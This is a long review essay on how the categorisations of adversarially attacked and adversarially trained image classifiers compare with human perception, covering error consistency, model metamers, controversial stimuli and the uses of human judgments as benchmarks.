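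Zhou and Firestone's paper supports the modest conclusion that people's guesses are better than many had assumed, but it also makes stronger claims. It reports that 98% of people beat chance when choosing between two labels and calls this "surprisingly universal agreement", which is easy to misread as agreement on nearly every image. It also concludes that people pick up on "deeper features" than shared colour, because they preferred the network's first choice to its second, such as "bagel" to "pretzel". But they did so only 62% of the time, and the network typically gave its first choice more than 99% confidence, so the second had less than 1% and need not have looked much like the picture.

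Lepori and Firestone (2020) later argued in *Can you hear me now?* that direct questions can make people and machines seem less alike than they are, because people can't always report what they have perceived. Their example is adversarial speech, which people can't write down but partly understand. The same reasoning favours giving people only two labels to choose from, just as people who had "missed" a line showed that they knew something about it when asked a left-or-right question. But a task that is good at detecting a faint resemblance can't show that the resemblance is strong.

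Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks' mistake may not be so strange. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but when a network must choose a label, its output can't show this difference. Perhaps "bagel" is just the best label available, as it was for the people in the experiments.

This may explain why the network picks a label at all, but not why it is so confident. An unsure network could spread its probability over many labels, much as people spread their answers. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, an early version of the critique, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) also asked people how sure they were, and the ratings people gave were far below the network's 99.6%.

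Zhou and Firestone point out that a network's last step exaggerates small differences between scores, and that the same step could make a group of people look confident. The network turns its scores into probabilities by raising *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score. If 40 people vote for one picture and 30 for another, treating the votes as scores gives odds of *e*^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. But the result depends on the units. If there are 167 voters, the same votes expressed as fractions are 0.24 and 0.18, which give odds of only 1.06 to 1. Training determines the scale of a network's scores, but votes have no such scale, so this calculation can't show how confident people are.

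## Whether networks that resist perturbations categorize images as people do

The networks that confidently labelled golden blobs "bagel" had no training against adversarial images. Robust networks have such training, and perturbations computed for them can strongly change what people report, but their categories only partly match people's. On some tests they come closer to people than ordinary networks do. However, they still confidently mislabel images that people agree about, and the most robust networks have not been the most human-like.

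### What adversarial training does

Adversarial training adds an attack to each step of ordinary training:

1. The program takes a photograph with its correct label, such as "golden retriever".
2. It changes the pixels, by no more than ε, in the direction that raises the penalty.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on the perturbed picture, still using the label "golden retriever".

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average penalty small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* penalty small:

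average over photographs of [ max over perturbations within ε of −log *p* ]

where *p* is the probability on the correct label. No program can check every allowed perturbation, so it takes a few steps towards a bad one. Researchers then have to test whether the finished network withstands stronger attacks.

Itay Reznik, Moshe Sipper, Raz Lapid and Tal Golan chose four of the best robust networks for their 2026 study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The networks' makers had trained them with an ε of 4 and three attack steps per photograph. These are their accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, before and after a set of strong attacks with the same ε:

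| Network | Type | Unperturbed | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | self-attention | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | self-attention | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even Swin-L lost 17 points, and a better attack might make it lose more. So the answers of robust networks are mostly, but not completely, stable for images close to ordinary photographs.

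Adversarial training provides no guarantee for larger changes to an image. Two unrelated photographs usually differ by far more than 4 levels per colour value, so the training covers only a tiny region around each one. Moving the retriever slightly to the left can be enough to take the picture outside that region. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet-50 with ordinary training to four versions with increasingly strong adversarial training. Stronger adversarial training made the network rely more on shape than texture, as people do. But it also made the network more vulnerable to random degradations of the image, and turning a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy.

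### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

One way to compare categories is to degrade photographs until both people and networks make mistakes, then check whether they make them on the same pictures. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image here if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of the images right, and they agree on 85%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement would be 68%. Then κ = (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53.

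Klein and colleagues proved that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the share of images on which one copies the other's success or failure. The network in the example behaves as if it had copied the person's result on 53% of the images and been right on a random 80% of the others, so the two would agree on 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.68 = 85% of the images.

κ is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. Suppose the person gets 60% right and the network 90%, and the network fails only on images where the person also fails. No network with that accuracy could match the person's errors more closely, but κ is only 0.29. A network that made no mistakes would score 0. A low κ can therefore result from the network's higher accuracy, even when people also fail on every image it gets wrong.

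In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 pictures like the cat with elephant skin. κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and a standard ResNet-50. It was slightly higher, at 0.080, between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50 and the recurrent CORnet-S scored 0.711 with each other, despite their quite different designs. The networks' errors were thus more like each other than people's errors were, and had little relation to people's errors.

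*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* applies κ to recordings from two macaques and argues that some of that gap may come from differences in accuracy. κ averaged 0.13 between networks and monkeys, which is low but higher than the typical values between networks and people. It was only 0.22 between the two monkeys, so a network's score means little without a score between two brains on the same test for comparison.

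The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues was much larger, with 52 networks, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose from 16 categories. The highest average κ with people was 0.281, for CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. DenseNet-201, a standard convolutional network, scored 0.212. More accurate networks also made more human-like errors on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), but not on the other 12, which included rotated and low-contrast pictures.

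On sketches, adversarially trained networks failed on much the same pictures as most other networks, while people failed on different ones. A network's training photographs seemed to affect which errors it made more than its design did. On pictures reduced to outlines, ResNet-50's errors overlapped heavily with those of VGG-16, an older design trained on the same photographs (κ = 0.68), but much less with those of another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in different styles (κ = 0.10). If networks pick up whatever regularities their photographs contain, two networks that share a training set should share many errors. Adversarial training changes the photographs only slightly, so it may leave most of those regularities in place.

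### Newer distortions

Networks trained on images from the web have probably seen plenty of blur and noise, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles cut from other photographs, and another covers it with unrelated image patches. Nineteen people classified 11,400 distorted pictures into 16 categories, and the team compared their errors with those of many networks. The best networks were at least as accurate as the best person, but their errors still differed from people's. κ ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's main text, and from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption.

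Li and colleagues conclude that networks have become more accurate but not more human-like. They suggest that networks sometimes succeed by using bits of background that remain visible when patches hide most of the object. That is plausible, but their κ values are weak evidence for it, for two reasons.

Only one person saw each picture, so the agreement between people (κ) is unknown. If κ between two people would have been 0.45, the best networks were already as human-like as this test could show.

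The team also appears to have calculated κ across all strengths of distortion together, which can inflate it. Suppose a person and a network each get 90% of the pictures right in an easy half and 10% right in a heavily distorted half. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, they agree on 82% of the pictures. Their overall accuracy is 50%, so the expected agreement is 50% and κ is 0.64, entirely because heavy distortion is hard for both. The 2021 study avoided this by calculating κ separately for each strength and then averaging, so the similar ranges in the two studies don't show that nothing changed between them.

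The earlier study also found that people's errors were more consistent with each other's than with those of the networks of the time. This difference remained when Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals. For future tests, they recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and accuracies of around 75%, which leaves enough errors to compare.

### Different images that a network treats as the same

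Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer to pictures that people can barely tell apart, but it doesn't directly stop the network from treating very different pictures, such as a retriever and a patch of coloured noise, as the same thing. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such cases. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't distinguish, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow.

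To make a metamer for a network, the team recorded how one of its layers responded to an ordinary photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that layer. All later layers receive their input from that one, so they respond almost identically too, and the network gives both pictures the same label. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should at least recognize what the new picture shows.

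People could categorize metamers from early layers because these looked much like the original photographs. Most metamers from the last layers of ten ordinary networks looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than guessing.

People recognized late-layer metamers significantly more often when the networks had been adversarially trained, though still less often than ordinary photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so training on altered pictures does not by itself explain the improvement.

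Among networks that were already robust, more robustness did not clearly make metamers easier to recognize. Across 26 ordinary and robust networks, robustness and the recognizability of metamers had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between the two groups. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which could be due to chance (p = 0.099), though with so few networks a true correlation of 0.6 is still possible. Two modified AlexNets give better evidence that recognizability depends on more than robustness. One avoided a common flaw in how networks shrink images, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but people recognized far more of the first network's metamers.

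Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognize metamers from ordinary networks. The metamers that other networks did recognize were largely the ones that people recognized. A network therefore differs from other networks in many of the same ways it differs from people, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks. People might have quirks of their own, but nobody can test this by computing metamers for a person's brain.

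### Images that set two robust networks against each other

Metamers that look like noise don't show where a network's boundary lies between categories such as lion and race car. To test this boundary, Reznik and colleagues made controversial stimuli, images to which two networks confidently give different labels. Earlier attempts had changed pixels directly, but with two robust networks this often produced images in which people couldn't recognize anything, much like fooling images.

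The new study used an image generator that had learned from ImageNet photographs. It turns 128 numbers and a mixture of two categories into a picture. For each image, the team chose two networks and gave each a target, for example "lion" for ResNet-101 and "race car" for Swin-L. A search program then tried 22 sets of numbers at a time, scored the resulting pictures and concentrated its next attempts around the best ones, for up to 500 rounds. The score to minimize was

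−log *p*₁(lion) − log *p*₂(race car)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.31, so the program can't succeed by convincing only one network.

The four networks form six pairs, and the eight categories give 56 ways to assign two different targets. The team kept the three most controversial images for each combination of pair and targets, for a total of 1,008 images (6 × 56 × 3). Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so ten people judged each image. They chose between the two target labels without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

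These images have no correct label, so error consistency doesn't apply. The team instead counted how often a network and a person chose the same label. Because people differ, even a perfect model couldn't match everyone. To estimate this limit, called the human noise ceiling, the team predicted each person's answer from the majority of the nine others who saw the same image. These predictions were correct 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks, tested on the images made to target them, matched people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

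The networks matched people's answers no better when people agreed with each other or felt certain. When all ten people agreed, the networks matched them on 45.3% to 54.5% of the images. In trials where people said they were certain, the networks matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other people's answers predicted theirs more than 92% of the time. The strength of a network's preference for one label was at most weakly related to people's confidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, and the other two were not significantly above zero.

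### Why the networks had to average 50%

These scores had to average 50%, so the average doesn't show that robust networks predict people's choices no better than chance. Each image targets two networks that give it opposite labels, so whichever label a person picks matches exactly one of them. The four scores would average 50% even if all four networks agreed with people about nearly every ordinary photograph, because the search program would still look for the exceptions.

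The design left open whether one network would do better than its rivals. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement, and found that this network would match them about 86% of the time on its own targeted images. Each rival would match these simulated people on 14% of the images that set it against that network. If the rivals did equally well against one another, each would average (14 + 50 + 50)/3, or 38%.

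| Network | Measured | If ResNet-101 categorized images as people do |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 86% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 38% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 38% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 38% |

The measured scores look nothing like the last column, and this is still true if another network replaces ResNet-101. Even in the most lopsided of the six pairs, people sided with one network over the other 57.9% of the time, a difference from an even split that could be due to chance. So none of the four networks draws its boundaries where people do, and none is clearly closer than the rest. The scores don't measure how far the networks' boundaries are from people's.

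Two people would also average 50% if an experimenter tested them only on pictures that they label differently. This is another reason not to compare the networks' 50% directly with the 85% ceiling, which comes from people tested on pictures that were not chosen to make them disagree.

### How large the gap is for networks that were not targets

A network's average match with people is not fixed in advance on images it played no part in making. On images made for other pairs of networks, the four networks matched people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. The team also tested 17 other robust networks on all 1,008 images. These networks matched a person 67.3% of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people matched each other 81.3% of the time, 14 points more often than a network matched a person (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

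The figure for two people is lower than the noise ceiling because one person's answer predicts another's less well than a majority vote does. It is also the better comparison here because it treats each network as another participant. Guessing would give 50% agreement. People agreed with one another 31 percentage points more often than that, and networks agreed with people 17 points more often, which is a little more than half the margin between people.

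The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The team selected these images because robust networks disagree about them, and many of the 17 networks share a general design with one of the four targets. An image that misleads Swin-L may well mislead other Swin networks, even though the team left out the networks most closely related to the targets. The selection also explains why the networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people, whereas on degraded photographs networks tend to make the same errors. The team did not similarly select images that people disagree about.

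The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved these networks closer to people or further from them. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues describe suggests it moves them closer. When researchers made small, simple images designed to make robust and ordinary networks disagree, people tended to agree with the robust network. This fits the metamer result, though robust networks could still be wrong about many images.

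Among the 17 networks, those that best withstood attacks did not agree more with people. The team compared two measures of agreement with each network's size, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With 17 networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Adversarial training might bring only a small benefit because it constrains a network's answers only within a few pixel levels of a photograph, and the generator's pictures lie far outside that range. For those pictures, the network's boundary between lions and race cars depends on whatever else it has learned. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what images of each category look like, instead of only how to tell the categories apart. Such classifiers predicted people's choices better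 on small images, and versions built from text-to-image generators make errors more like people's on larger ones. Nobody has yet tested them on controversial images made from ImageNet categories.

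## What human perception can and cannot be a benchmark for

On pictures designed to make robust networks disagree, other networks agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than a second person did. A psychologist who wants a model of human vision should count that gap against the networks. An engineer who uses human judgments only as a guide to correct answers has less reason to do so, because those pictures have no correct answers.

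Researchers use human perception in at least five ways:

- as the source of correct labels
- as an accuracy to match
- as proof that robust vision is possible
- as a design to imitate
- as the judge of whether a change to an image is harmless

People suit some of these roles better than others, and it often matters which people an experimenter tests and how long they may look.

### The source of correct labels

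"Horse" means what people use it to mean, and people who look carefully at a photograph nearly always agree on whether it shows one. So if a network's label differs from theirs, the network is wrong. This argument works for ordinary photographs but fails when a perturbation changes what careful viewers see, because the label they gave the original may no longer fit.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often an attack that fools a network also stops people from recognising the original object. They attacked their most robust network on 10,000 photographs (32 pixels square) in ten classes, with an ε of 8, and it misclassified 2,629 of them. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled those perturbed pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four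 labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people had made the same mistake as the network, and the rest showed no clear object.

Assuming people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%. The team also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, and the trend suggested a limit of about 90%. They concluded that much of the remaining error comes from labels that no longer match the pictures.

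The close match between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. People got about 64% of the 2,629 perturbed pictures right, and the reported drop of 25% from the originals implies that they misclassified more than a tenth of the originals. So at least three in ten of their errors on the perturbed pictures would probably have happened without an attack. The sample of three researchers is also very small, as the team acknowledges.

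Still, the study shows that 100% is the wrong target. If a network should match the original label on every valid picture and no others, its target accuracy on this set is 92.7%. That may be too low, because a picture with no clear object can still contain traces of the labeled object that people can't use, and a network that finds them hasn't made a mistake. The original label clearly contradicts human perception only in the roughly 280 pictures where most people saw the same wrong object. Excluding only those pictures gives a target of about 97%.

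The target would change with the network, because attacking a different network produces different pictures. If a network labelled every picture exactly as careful viewers do, an attacker could change its answer only by changing theirs. Every successful attack would then produce an invalid picture, meaning one that viewers no longer give its original label. Scoring by the original labels would still count each of these pictures as a failure by the network. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and people's from 90.5% to 96.5%.

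### An accuracy to match

If people do a job well enough, a network that scores as high as they do on the same job should also be good enough. This assumes that the test resembles the job, that the network's mistakes do no more harm than people's, and that there is one human score to match.

Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds to look at each distorted photograph and two more to choose one of 16 categories. These are the percentages correct, with the scores of EVA-G, the best model overall, and GPT-4o:

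| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from tiles of other photographs | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Strips shifted sideways, colours displaced | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
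| Covered with image patches | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

GPT-4o is more accurate than the average person and slightly less accurate than the best one, so whether it has reached human accuracy depends on which person it is compared with. The best person's score, 55.2%, is also a composite. Each participant apparently saw only two of the six kinds of distortion, and the score is the average of the top scores on each kind, each from a group of roughly six people.

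Accuracy on these pictures can exceed both human scores. When the team trained another network on photographs with the same distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. The pictures therefore contain a lot of information that people don't use, at least without practice.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. Assuming that people can recognize images despite almost any distortion is an example, since the average participant got fewer than half of these pictures right.

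A model's measured agreement with humans also depends on whether it is compared with one person or with a majority. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded the same 168 images, and two of them gave the same grade only 57.6% of the time on average. An automatic judge also graded the images. On a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses, it scored between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person but 0.73 against the majority, which was higher than any two people scored against each other. Taking the majority reduces the effect of individual graders being strict or lenient. A fair test should therefore compare both the model and a person with the same majority, calculated without that person's grades.

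More recent models do very well on questions that most people find easy, but not consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the team required them to succeed consistently, on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%.

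Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The 73% depends partly on how the team chose the questions, since they kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test, also attributes most failures to perception. Of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models, it attributes 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

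Part of the drop in consistency follows from the error rate on a single try. A model or a person who is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So people would have to repeat the questions too before anyone could say whether they are more consistent than the model.

### What a system knows and what its limits let it show

Given four tries, the five best models succeeded at least once on every group of related questions. Their failures therefore look more like slips than missing abilities, although a model that guesses will also sometimes be right.

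Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from cognitive science to such cases. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it actually does under its limits. A person who calls a cat a dog after seeing it for 65 milliseconds still knows what cats look like. A network may likewise have learned what it needs but fail because of how an experimenter tests it. To distinguish failures of performance from failures of competence, Firestone asks for the comparable limits and matched tasks that Lonnqvist and colleagues discuss.

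The giant-target experiment met few of these demands, so its results show a difference in performance. Giving the detectors a sharp image of only one small region at a time would make it a better test of competence.

A user may care only about performance. Someone who buys a detector to search suitcases will use it with its real limits, alongside a screener who has only a few seconds. Handicapping the detector to make the comparison fair would give that buyer the wrong answer.

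In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) raise the opposite worry, that comparisons make networks and people look more alike than they are. A network can predict people's errors and brain activity well using features that people don't use, and tests on the usual collections of photographs can't reveal this. For example, CRTNet's accuracy tracked people's just as closely when the network received the object without the scene. Many researchers call networks the best models of human vision because they predict errors and brain activity better than other models do, but Bowers and colleagues argue that networks account for almost none of the results of controlled experiments, in which psychologists change one thing at a time.

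The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes such an experiment. When researchers kept a figure's parts but moved the top one underneath, people changed their classification and the network didn't. The post also quotes an argument that peer review rewards studies that highlight similarities and play down differences.

In their reply to Bowers and colleagues, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework that researchers can extend and use to study vision as a whole without neglecting individual psychological effects. That is a good reason to keep working with networks, but it doesn't make a high correlation stronger evidence of a shared method.

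Firestone and Bowers and colleagues disagree less than it may seem, since a network can both fail and succeed for superficial reasons. A researcher who blames every difference between networks and people on the test conditions, but takes every similarity at face value, will conclude that networks resemble people regardless of the data.

### Proof that robust vision is possible

Small perturbations that ruin an ordinary network's accuracy hardly affect people. Since people are physical systems that learned to see from a limited amount of experience, their robustness shows that a system can see accurately without being vulnerable to such perturbations.

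The problem with this argument is that people have been tested only on perturbations computed to fool something else. Even so, perturbations from a robust network led them to pick the attacker's chosen animal more than half the time. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly warn that their own figures don't show how people would do under a direct attack.

It is fairer to test both people and networks on transferred perturbations, which a program made by attacking other networks. In the brief-viewing experiment, the test networks lost most of their accuracy on these images, while people lost only a few percentage points. The test networks were similar to the attacked ones, but that probably doesn't fully explain so large a gap. People's performance is therefore good evidence that vision can resist transferred perturbations much better than ordinary networks do, though it doesn't show that any system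 can resist an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

Human performance also does not show that current training methods will match it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people's accuracy on the tiny photographs in their study would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors common in 2024, even with unlimited training pictures. Better methods could lower this figure, and the team's network already beat the previous record with less computation.

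### A design to imitate

Engineers who want human-like robustness might try to copy the visual system:

1. Human vision is accurate and robust.
2. Particular parts of its design make it so.
3. A network with those parts would be accurate and robust too.

It is hard to find the right parts. Feedback looked promising, but robust networks without feedback produced the perturbations that people find hardest to resist, and a recurrent network modelled on the primate brain made much the same errors as an ordinary one. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also found that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that other researchers had thought required it. Lonnqvist and colleagues report that putting a simulated primary visual cortex at the front of a network barely improved its score on a common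 test of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour.

Some human traits may not be worth copying. Lonnqvist and colleagues use visual illusions as an example. Researchers mostly don't know whether illusions are flaws or side effects of something useful, and people differ so much that some don't experience certain illusions. A network that sees an illusion therefore resembles only some people, and seeing it may not improve the network's vision.

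People's failure to notice a giant toothbrush raises the same question. Expecting objects to be their usual size may help people reject look-alikes, but a detector that relied on the same expectation would probably miss giant objects too. Strong expectations already cause errors in current models. In one case in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a model detects that a word in a picture is misspelled but then reports the correct spelling, although the question asks for the text as it appears. To keep the benefits of expectation without these errors, a designer could have the model report both what it found and how unusual that was.

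### The judge of whether a change is harmless

Researchers usually justify a limit on ε by appealing to what people can see. They argue that a change people can't see doesn't alter the picture's content, so the right answer stays the same, and a network that changes its answer has made a mistake.

An ε of 8 is a common limit, and Bartoldson and colleagues introduce their work as a search for networks that resist *imperceptible* perturbations. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people fail to notice such changes. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds. The pictures were ten photographs, each in an unperturbed version and in versions with an ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Participants first saw examples of perturbed and unperturbed pictures, then judged whether each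 of the 50 had been perturbed.

| ε | How often people noticed the perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost never |
| 2 | in fewer than half of the pictures |
| 4 | in more than half |
| 8 | in over 80% |

Four fifths of the pictures were perturbed, so people could have scored well by always answering "yes", but their low rate at an ε of 1 shows that they didn't. These rates are probably higher than in everyday life, where nobody warns people or shows them several versions of the same photograph. Even so, the results make it hard to call an ε of 8 imperceptible.

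The usual argument against networks is strongest at an ε of 1, where a change that people almost always overlooked reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on these birds from 73.7% to 0.15%.

But an unnoticed change can still be harmful. At an ε of 2, perturbations shifted people's choices between two pictures by about two points, though even viewers who have been warned usually miss changes of that size. In a medical scan, people may overlook the detail that matters, such as a speck of calcium. Conversely, people can easily see a perturbation with an ε of 32, and most still recognize the cat.

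It is therefore better to test whether careful viewers still give the picture the same label than whether they notice a change. Experimenters have to check each picture, because the same ε leaves one horse recognizable and turns another into something else. The test also covers only distinctions that the viewers can make. Most people can't tell apart the 200 species in the bird collection, so they can judge whether a picture still shows a warbler, but not which species of warbler it shows.

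### People as a safeguard

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that when people supervise a network, small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones, because an operator can often spot a large one. This is right if the operator only looks for tampering. But an operator who also identifies the object will catch the network's error on a perturbed stop sign without noticing anything odd about the picture, as long as it still looks like a stop sign to them.

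This works because people and networks tend to fail on different inputs. Suppose a program and a screener each miss 10% of the weapons in suitcases, and staff open a suitcase if either of them reports a weapon. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the weapons. If they always miss the same ones, both miss 10%, and the second observer adds nothing. Error consistency (κ), calculated over the suitcases that contain weapons, covers the cases in between:

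share of weapons both miss = κ × 10% + (1 − κ) × 1%

| κ | Weapons both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.28 | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 10% |

The best average score between a network and people on degraded photographs was 0.28, while two networks could reach about 0.7 with each other. If suitcases gave similar values, the mismatch that makes a network a poor model of human vision would also make it useful alongside a person, because adding a person to the program would prevent far more misses than adding a second program.

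The gain comes with more false alarms. If each observer flags 5% of the harmless suitcases, and the errors are unrelated, staff will open nearly 10% of them. People get tired and programs don't, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, so the screener's 10% miss rate may rise during a long shift.

The order of the checks matters even more. If the screener looks only at suitcases that the program has flagged, they never see the weapons it missed. If each misses 10% of weapons and their misses are unrelated, together they find only 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so the share of missed weapons rises from 10% to 19%. Human review of this kind reduces false alarms, but it can't protect against a program that somebody has fooled into reporting nothing.

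The low figures in the table also assume that nobody has chosen the contents of the suitcase to exploit either observer. If an attacker packs an item that the program always misses, only the screener can find it, and the pair's miss rate goes back up to 10%. If the item is also an unusual size, the screener may dismiss it too.

### Images altered to sway people

Adversarial images could also target people. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that somebody might train networks on people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look, then use those networks to perturb a photograph for a news report or political advertisement. There is no correct impression of a face, so a slight perturbation could shift a viewer's impression without causing a mistake they might later discover.

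The evidence so far suggests that an attacker would have to choose between a subtle change and a strong effect. Perturbations small enough to escape notice had only a tiny effect, even on people comparing two nearly identical pictures. Those that strongly changed people's answers were typically about 20 levels, several times the size at which people in the survey usually noticed tampering. But the survey's perturbations look different from these. They were made to fool classifiers and can look like noise, whereas perturbations from robust networks can resemble parts of real objects. People might therefore take an altered mouth for the politician's expression.

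A direct test would show each person one photograph of a face, with either a perturbation meant to make it look trustworthy or the same perturbation flipped upside down. People would rate how trustworthy the face looked, and only then would the experimenter ask whether anything about the picture seemed odd. The test would also need to compare the perturbation's effect with that of ordinary methods, since an editor who wants a politician to look trustworthy can already choose a flattering photograph, with no limit on how much the pixels differ (ε).
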